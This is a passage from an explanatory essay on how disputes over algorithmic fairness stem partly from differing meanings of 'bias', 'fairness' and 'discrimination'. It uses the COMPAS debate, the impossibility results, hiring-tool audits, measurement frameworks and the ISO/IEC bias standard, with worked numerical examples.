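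In the argument about COMPAS, the criminologists insisted on a narrow, technical meaning of "bias", while many FairML researchers were willing to apply the word to unequal error rates as well. This complicates the first section's suggestion that FairML has the narrow vocabulary and social scientists the wide one.

### Why both sides could be right

A score can pass one side's test and fail the other's, as an invented example shows. Groups a and b have 100 defendants each. In group a, 50 will reoffend, and in group b, 20 will.

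| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Share of all reoffenders flagged | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Predictive parity holds, since 60% of the flagged people in each group reoffend. The score also identifies the same share of reoffenders in each group, and it meets Thorndike's requirement, because the number flagged in each group equals the number who reoffend. Yet somebody who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group a as in group b, because group a has more wrong flags and fewer people who will not reoffend.

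To derive the general relation for a group of N people, let p be the base rate, here the share who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders who are flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged.

The group has N × p reoffenders, so the number of correct flags is N × p × TPR. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. When PPV is 60%, for instance, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

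FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group a this is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.4, and in group b it is 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.1.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives this equation in slightly different notation. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, an imperfect score must have different false positive rates for the two groups, different true positive rates, or both. In Chouldechova's version of ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

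The equation guarantees that at least one of the two error rates will differ between the groups, but it does not determine which. A court could reduce group a's false positive rate to 10% and keep predictive parity, but only by flagging so few people that it identified 15% of group a's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group b's. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* therefore slightly overstated the result in reporting that the design of such formulas guarantees more wrong flags for black defendants.

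Differing base rates also explain only part of the disparity in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had given higher-risk scores to the same share of black and white reoffenders, and those scores had been equally accurate for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

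Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that the average score of reoffenders is the same in each group, and the third is that the average score of non-reoffenders is the same in each group.

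Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend. If y is the average score of reoffenders and x that of everybody else, then

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Suppose reoffenders have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. Non-reoffenders must then average 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50%, but only 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 20%. Both averages can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect, with every reoffender scoring 1 and every non-reoffender scoring 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to human judges who estimate risk without a computer.

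Even COMPAS's defenders used different fairness criteria. Chouldechova points out that Flores and colleagues tested for calibration and Northpointe for predictive parity, and a score can satisfy one without the other. Suppose a score of 8 means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, and a score of 10 means 80%. If all the flagged people in one group score 8 and all those in the other score 10, the score is calibrated but fails predictive parity, because 60% of the flagged people in the first group reoffend, compared with 80% in the second.

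Equalising the error rates has a drawback too. Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Under that reinterpretation, according to ProPublica, 69% of the black defendants who were flagged reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro preferred equal error rates, which he and two colleagues had proposed as a definition of "nondiscrimination". He described predictive parity as "optimal discrimination", because innocent people in one group bear more of the burden of the score's uncertainty. But achieving equal error rates may require a different cutoff for each race, and many social scientists and lawyers would call that discrimination.

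### How much of the quarrel was about words?

In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) cite the argument as an example of the needless disputes that arise when people use terms loosely or define them differently. They say it resulted "in part" from unclear ideas of how to assess fairness.

Some of the exchanges were misunderstandings about terms. Northpointe and ProPublica both used "error" for mistakes divided by a total, but they used different totals. Flores and colleagues wrote as if "bias" had one legitimate meaning, so they treated ProPublica's use of a different measure as incompetence and even questioned whether the journalists had followed their own code of ethics. If each side had named its criterion, they could have agreed fairly quickly that the false positive rates differed and that the scores were roughly calibrated.

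Mulligan and colleagues also find confusion over the word "algorithm". Computer scientists usually mean a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, while many social scientists include the people who use it. The sociologist Angèle Christin found probation officers who adjusted the information they entered until a risk tool produced the score they thought a defendant deserved. Those officers are part of the algorithm in the wider sense but not in the computer scientists' sense, and a study of its formula would not reveal what they did.

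Defining every term would not have ended the dispute, because the criteria conflict whatever anyone calls them. Mulligan and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how well the tool performed. Corbett-Davies and several co-authors (2016) had reached a similar conclusion in the *Washington Post*, calling the underlying disagreement "a subtle ethical question". A judge has reason to want a score of 7 to mean the same for everybody, while a defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care more about the chance of being wrongly flagged.

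Testing researchers in the 1970s wrote their definitions of fairness as equations and still could not agree. Darlington's shared notation showed that they had to choose between Cleary's criterion and Thorndike's, but not which to choose. Linn concluded that the formulas contained implicit values, which researchers needed to discuss openly. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on such definitions seems to have stopped soon after 1976.

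Both sides in the COMPAS dispute also accepted new arrests as the measure of reoffending. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police patrol one group's neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 30 of its reoffenders, compared with 15 in the other. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would flag twice as many people in the first group as in the second. It would pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's, because it would make no mistakes by the only available measure. Thorndike had identified this weakness in 1971. Flores and colleagues partly allowed for it when they wrote that racial differences in rearrest rates reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour.

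Vocabulary therefore explains some of the hostility but not the central disagreement. It also did not confuse researchers for long, since Kleinberg and colleagues posted their proof about four months after ProPublica's story. But Narayanan says the academic debate over the criteria made little difference to public opinion, because ProPublica's figures "seemed to speak for themselves". Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in a ruling that allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing.

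The COMPAS dispute is also weaker evidence of a gap between "discrimination" and "unfairness" than readers might expect from its fame. ProPublica, Northpointe and the criminologists all compared black defendants with white ones, so they disagreed about how to measure the same kind of wrong. Wider complaints, such as that defendants could not see or challenge their scores, played a much smaller part.

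### Hiring software that passes a bias audit

The difference between discrimination and wider unfairness matters more in hiring. An early American case mixed the two. In 1964 an official in Illinois found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant, by using a five-minute screening test that did not allow for the unequal circumstances in which people had grown up. The state's supreme court avoided deciding whether this was discrimination by finding that Myart had passed the test.

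Testing specialists later learned to ask separately whether a test is valid, whether it has measurement bias, and whether an employer uses its scores fairly. A hiring test is valid if its scores predict how well people do the job. A test has measurement bias if people with the same ability get different results depending on their group.

Measurement bias can affect a single question. Suppose a reading test includes a question about a sailing passage. Among applicants who read equally well, 80% of those from the coast answer it correctly, but only 50% of those from inland do. The question partly tests knowledge of boats. Test developers have looked for such questions since the late 1970s by comparing people from different groups who have the same overall score. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent check on the individual inputs to a machine-learning model.

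Automated hiring tools include video interviews that software scores, and games in which, for example, candidates decide when to pop a balloon on the screen. Narayanan writes that bias audits have become standard in this industry, and that vendors use them as a selling point. But as far as he knew in August 2025, no vendor had allowed an independent audit of validity.

An audit that covers only group disparities is not enough, because an employer who hires at random could pass it. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 30 in each group would do the job well. If the employer draws 30 names at random from each group, on average 9 of those 30 would do the job well.

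| | Each group |
|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Good applicants hired | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Hires who turn out well | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The lottery satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity. It would even satisfy Cleary's definition, since the prediction that 30% of people will succeed is right for both groups, whatever number they draw. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that the lottery has no bias of any of these kinds, even though 21 good applicants in each group are rejected by chance and most of the people hired cannot do the job well.

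American law gives employers little reason to look further, because a disparate-impact claim starts with a disparity between groups. If a tool selects the same share of every group, the employer may never have to show that the tool is related to the job.

The few outside tests of these products have raised doubts about them. Narayanan cites a 2021 investigation in which the journalists Elisa Harlan and Oliver Schnuck tested Retorio, a program that analyses videos of job candidates. The same video received a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. Marking a candidate down for sitting in front of a bare wall is a failure of accuracy, and a bias audit could easily miss it.

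This is limited evidence about the industry. Retorio is a single product that may have changed since 2021, and an effect on its scores does not show how many employers made different decisions as a result. The absence of independent validity audits does not prove that the tools fail to predict performance, and Narayanan's doubts rest partly on how remote the tasks seem from the work. But without such audits, a clean bias audit gives an employer little reason to believe that a tool works.

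Narayanan describes another pattern that audits of individual tools cannot detect. Employers use this kind of screening mostly for lower-paid work, such as shop and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who design it. Lower-income people therefore bear most of the harm, even if each tool treats all its applicants alike.

The phrase "no bias" could easily mislead. An auditor may mean that selection rates are equal, a psychologist may understand that the test measures the same ability in every group, and a manager may assume that the results are accurate. But Narayanan's own explanation relies on incentives and would hold even if nobody were confused. Vendors get good publicity from bias audits while avoiding questions about validity, and employers save money. He suspects that many employers do not care whether the tools work, partly because ordinary interviews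 are not very good at identifying the best candidates either. If he is right, better terminology would make it easier to notice that the audits omit validity, but would not remove the reasons for omitting it.

### How often is vocabulary to blame?

Case reports can show that people used one word for different quantities, and sometimes that they criticised each other when they were answering different questions, but they can't show how common this is. Writers choose famous cases, and COMPAS became famous because people argued about it. When a statistician and a sociologist settle their terms informally, there is usually little written record of it.

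It is also hard to show afterwards that vocabulary caused a failure. Mulligan and colleagues interpret one dispute and do not compare it with similar disputes in which participants agreed on definitions. *Common Pitfalls for Studying the Human Side of Machine Learning*, a tutorial at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, states that computer scientists' definitions of words such as "fairness" cause "friction" with other disciplines and the public, but its abstract gives no measure of that friction.

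To measure the problem, researchers would need a sample of joint projects or published disagreements not chosen for their notoriety. They could then record how often a disagreement ended once the participants had defined their terms, and how often it continued because the participants wanted different things. The COMPAS dispute would fall mostly into the second group.

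## Proposals for a shared vocabulary

Clearer terms might have shown sooner that the argument over COMPAS was mostly about values, though they would not have settled it. Researchers have proposed three ways to clarify the terms. People could keep every meaning of "fair" and say which one they mean. They could treat fairness as social scientists treat other abstract concepts, and write down a definition before measuring it. Or they could agree on a single meaning for each disputed word.

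### Declaring a meaning

A glossary is the simplest aid. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) lists definitions from philosophy and computer science side by side. The philosophical entry defines "discrimination" as unfavourable treatment because of membership in certain demographic groups. The computer science entry gives two meanings, a source of unfairness that comes from human prejudice and a program that tries to tell real data from generated data. These entries show that the word is ambiguous, but not which meaning a particular speaker intends.

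Mulligan and colleagues wanted a tool for finding out what a speaker means by "fairness". They collected uses of the word from their own fields, which included applied mathematics, computer science, law and statistics, and followed the references into philosophy. They used the resulting overview of definitions to develop a "fairness analytic", a set of nearly twenty questions for a team to discuss. They modelled it on an earlier analytic for "privacy" that Mulligan had co-written.

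The questions come under six headings. The table takes one question from each, slightly reworded, and gives invented answers for an imaginary product that scores recorded video interviews for call-centre jobs.

| Heading | Question | The vendor's answer | A rejected applicant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | What is fairness for? | Ending the exclusion of certain groups | Recognising what each person can do |
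| Relationship to society | Where does the system end? | At the score | At the employer's decision, including the pass mark |
| Unfairness | What violates fairness? | Unequal selection rates | A score that depends on the furniture behind me |
| Protection | What should fairness provide? | Equal treatment of groups | An accurate score and a chance to challenge it |
| Provision | Who has to behave fairly? | The software's designers | The employer |
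| Context | When does somebody check? | Before the sale | After each rejection |

Without the table, the vendor and the applicant could argue for a long time before noticing that one means equal rates and the other means accurate scores. Another of the questions, "What's not fair?", concerns the difference between discrimination and unfairness, and its suggested answers include inequality, bias and discrimination. If a vendor answers only "discrimination", the buyer knows the vendor is using a narrow meaning and can ask who is checking for other kinds of unfairness.

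None of this determines whose answers should prevail. Mulligan and colleagues don't expect it to, since they want to expose differences rather than remove them. But if a vendor openly declares the narrow meaning, passes an audit based on it and sells the product as fair, the declaration does little for applicants who had no say in choosing that meaning.

### From a broad idea to a score

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from things they can observe, such as income. Choosing what to infer it from involves assumptions that may be wrong. For example, a researcher who uses income to represent socioeconomic status will rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low.

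Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is the same kind of concept, with the added difficulty that people disagree about what it is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the steps of measurement in a framework adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Wallach and colleagues developed it mainly for generative AI, but say that it also suits other machine-learning systems. Applied to hiring, with invented figures, the steps might look like this:

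| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Broad idea | Everything people mean by unfair hiring, including hostility, nepotism, careless scoring and secret criteria |
| Stated definition | Hiring is unfair to the extent that men and women who would do the job well have different chances of an interview |
| Instrument | A program that calculates the two rates, using supervisors' ratings to estimate who would do the job well |
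| Score | 80% for men and 74% for women, a gap of 6 percentage points |

The second step narrows "unfair" to "differs by group", which may be reasonable for a particular study. Problems arise when a team goes straight from the broad idea to the program, as Wallach and colleagues say machine-learning researchers often appear to do. The team never has to defend leaving out nepotism, because it never writes down a definition that excludes it. The program's output is still labeled "unfairness", and a manager who sees a score of zero may conclude that the firm's hiring is fair.

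Writing the definition separately also lets more people object to it. A job applicant who can't read code can point out that the second row omits nepotism. Whether supervisors' ratings are accurate is a separate question about measurement, and answering it would not resolve the applicant's complaint.

Wallach and colleagues found the same gap in two popular tests of whether language models repeat stereotypes. The tests' designers defined stereotypes only loosely and relied on paid online workers to interpret the definitions. Some workers might count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and others might not, so it is unclear what the scores mean.

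Social scientists check a measure's validity, meaning whether it captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the usual group comparisons leave out much of what philosophers, lawyers and social scientists mean by fairness. They cite the philosopher Richard Arneson, who describes four understandings of equal opportunity, and estimate that a comparison of rates could express one or two of them at most. They suggest that computer scientists like such comparisons partly because the calculation doesn't require looking beyond the system.

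Social scientists also check reliability, which means whether repeated measurements agree when the thing measured hasn't changed. This can reveal unfairness without comparing groups. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. They also describe a British benefits system that added up a claimant's pay over a rolling month. Somebody who received £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Checking whether the calculated income changed with the start date of the period could have exposed the fault.

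Reliability is not enough, however. A firm that promotes the owner's nephew every time is perfectly consistent.

Measurement theory doesn't determine which definition a team should adopt. Jacobs and Wallach say that arguments over definitions of fairness are often arguments about values, and that putting the definitions in mathematical form hides the choice from the people it affects. A written definition makes the choice visible, but the people who write the definition still have the most influence over the choice.

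### Fixing the meaning of "bias"

Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, have tried to settle the vocabulary. Their technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) contains the neutral definition mentioned earlier, in which bias is any systematic difference in treatment. This definition is useful in practice because an engineer and a critic can agree that a model is biased, and then discuss whether its bias is bad.

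The standard handles that second question by separating desired bias from unwanted bias. According to a passage quoted by the law firm Michalsons, bias is unwanted if it is "not intended in the objectives" of the system. The people who write the objectives therefore largely decide which biases are acceptable. If the owner of a family firm lists "keep management in the family" as an objective, software that favours the owner's nephew has a desired bias. The standard defines fairness separately, and that definition rules out favouritism. An auditor could therefore truthfully report no unwanted bias in a system that is unfair by the standard's own definition.

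The standard's contents list also shows a familiar narrowing from a broad definition of fairness to metrics that compare groups. The chapter on assessment names four such metrics: equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. The list continues with "other metrics", but a hurried team may well use only the named ones.

These choices matter because legislators have left key terms undefined. Barr and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness, and that New York City's detailed rules on bias audits of hiring software don't define bias. Companies therefore look to technical standards for guidance. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the ISO/IEC text unchanged, and the Singapore Standards eShop lists a 2026 edition. A committee's definition can thus settle a political question, such as whether an audit covers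 favouritism, without much public argument.

### Does relevance separate good bias from bad?

Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems: Biased models are fair models*, argue that treating everyone the same can be unfair, and that fairness sometimes requires bias. They imagine a model that designs a school curriculum from data on every child in the world. They consider this model unbiased because no group is missing from the data. But if it sets the same lessons at the same pace for everybody, it ignores the needs of a physically disabled boy and of a girl who is selectively mute.

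Lindloff and Siegert propose that a distinction along irrelevant lines is "Capital D Discrimination", or bad bias, while a distinction that takes account of relevant differences is good bias, or equity. Nobody objects to a simple program that sorts apples from cucumbers by colour and shape, because those features are relevant to the task, but sex is not relevant to most hiring decisions.

The subtitle overstates the argument, since a model with bad bias is both biased and unfair by the paper's own account. Although the paper is about fixing the meanings of words, it also uses "technical bias" in two ways, first for systematic errors that come from flawed data or algorithms and later for a neutral component of a neural network.

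Relevance works for apples because everyone agrees on the purpose of sorting them, but people often disagree about the purpose of sorting people. A factor can also be relevant to an outcome even though the decision-maker has no right to use it. If a restaurant's customers dislike an ethnic group, a waiter's ethnicity is relevant to the restaurant's profits, but most people would still call it discrimination to reject him for that reason. American law also prohibits the use of some predictive information. In an example from Mulligan and colleagues, a lender may not base a credit decision on marital status even if it is correlated with credit scores.

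Lindloff and Siegert could reply that by "relevant" they mean morally relevant, not just predictive. But people would then have to settle the moral question before applying the test. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), a majority of the US Supreme Court allowed a law school to consider applicants' race, while Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Constitution prohibited it. Both sides could have accepted that discrimination means using irrelevant characteristics and still disagreed about whether race was relevant. Jacobs and Wallach find a similar difficulty in a proposal to select people by their "quality", which assumes that quality is easy to measure and that everyone means the same thing by it.

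The test also removes the distinction that many social scientists want to keep. Kinship and a bookshelf in the background of a video interview are both irrelevant to how well somebody does a job. Taken literally, the test counts both the nephew's promotion and the bookshelf's effect on a score as discrimination, although neither singles out a social group. Lindloff and Siegert's own examples are race and gender, so they may not intend this, but a test of relevance alone doesn't exclude such cases. The test is still useful as a prompt, because anyone who calls a factor relevant has to say what it is relevant to.

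Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, offer a rival definition, taken from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, of bias as a violation of a symmetry standard that applies in the context. A coin is biased if it lands on one side more often than the other, so calling something biased need not express disapproval. The definition covers systematic errors and departures from an ideal procedure as well as unequal treatment. In one example, a food charity promises to rank requests by need and then by distance, but puts every request from certain places last. The charity departs from its own procedure and also treats applicants unequally.

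Waters and Honenberger propose a single fixed meaning for "bias", but their definition is very broad. They therefore recommend that anyone who calls a system biased also state which standard it violates, whether the violation is undesirable in that context, and why.

### Have teams tried these tools?

The papers that propose the fairness analytic and the measurement frameworks report no trial with real teams. Mulligan and colleagues applied their questions to the COMPAS dispute after it happened, which is a weak test because the same dispute motivated their work. One of them hoped to use the analytic in 16 Californian pilot programmes for pretrial risk assessment, but the paper came too early to include results. Wallach and colleagues draw one example from their own work in industry, but don't compare teams that used the framework with teams that didn't.

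Fairlearn's guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, recommends Jacobs and Wallach's validity checks to users of a fairness toolkit, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) draws on them to examine the use of language models as judges. These examples suggest some uptake, but they don't show that people understand one another better. Researchers could test that by giving engineers and sociologists the same audit report, with the terms defined in half the copies, and asking them to explain the report's claims.

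### Stating a finding without the disputed words

Researchers can also leave out "biased", "unfair" and "discriminatory" when they first state a result, and answer four questions instead:

1. Whom did they compare?
2. On what outcome?
3. Which factors did they hold equal?
4. What makes the difference wrong?

The table answers them for three cases from earlier sections.

| | Names on résumés | The nephew | The bookshelf |
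|---|---|---|---|
| Whom? | Applicants with black-sounding and white-sounding names | The nephew and a colleague | One candidate, with and without a bookshelf |
| What outcome? | A call from an employer | Promotion | An interview score |
| What was equal? | The quality of the résumés, on average | The post they both wanted | Everything else in the video |
| Why is it wrong? | Race should not affect who gets a call | The colleague was better at the job | Furniture says nothing about ability |

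A sociologist might call only the first case discrimination, and a FairML researcher might measure only the first, but both could understand all three. Some complaints involve no comparison. For example, if a defendant can't see or challenge a risk score, the answer to the first question is "nobody", so equalising rates between groups probably won't help.

The answer to the third question can change the size of a finding. For example, the perfect selector's 30-point gap between groups disappears if the comparison covers only equally qualified applicants. Researchers who agree on both results may still answer the fourth question differently if they disagree about who should bear the consequences of bad schooling.
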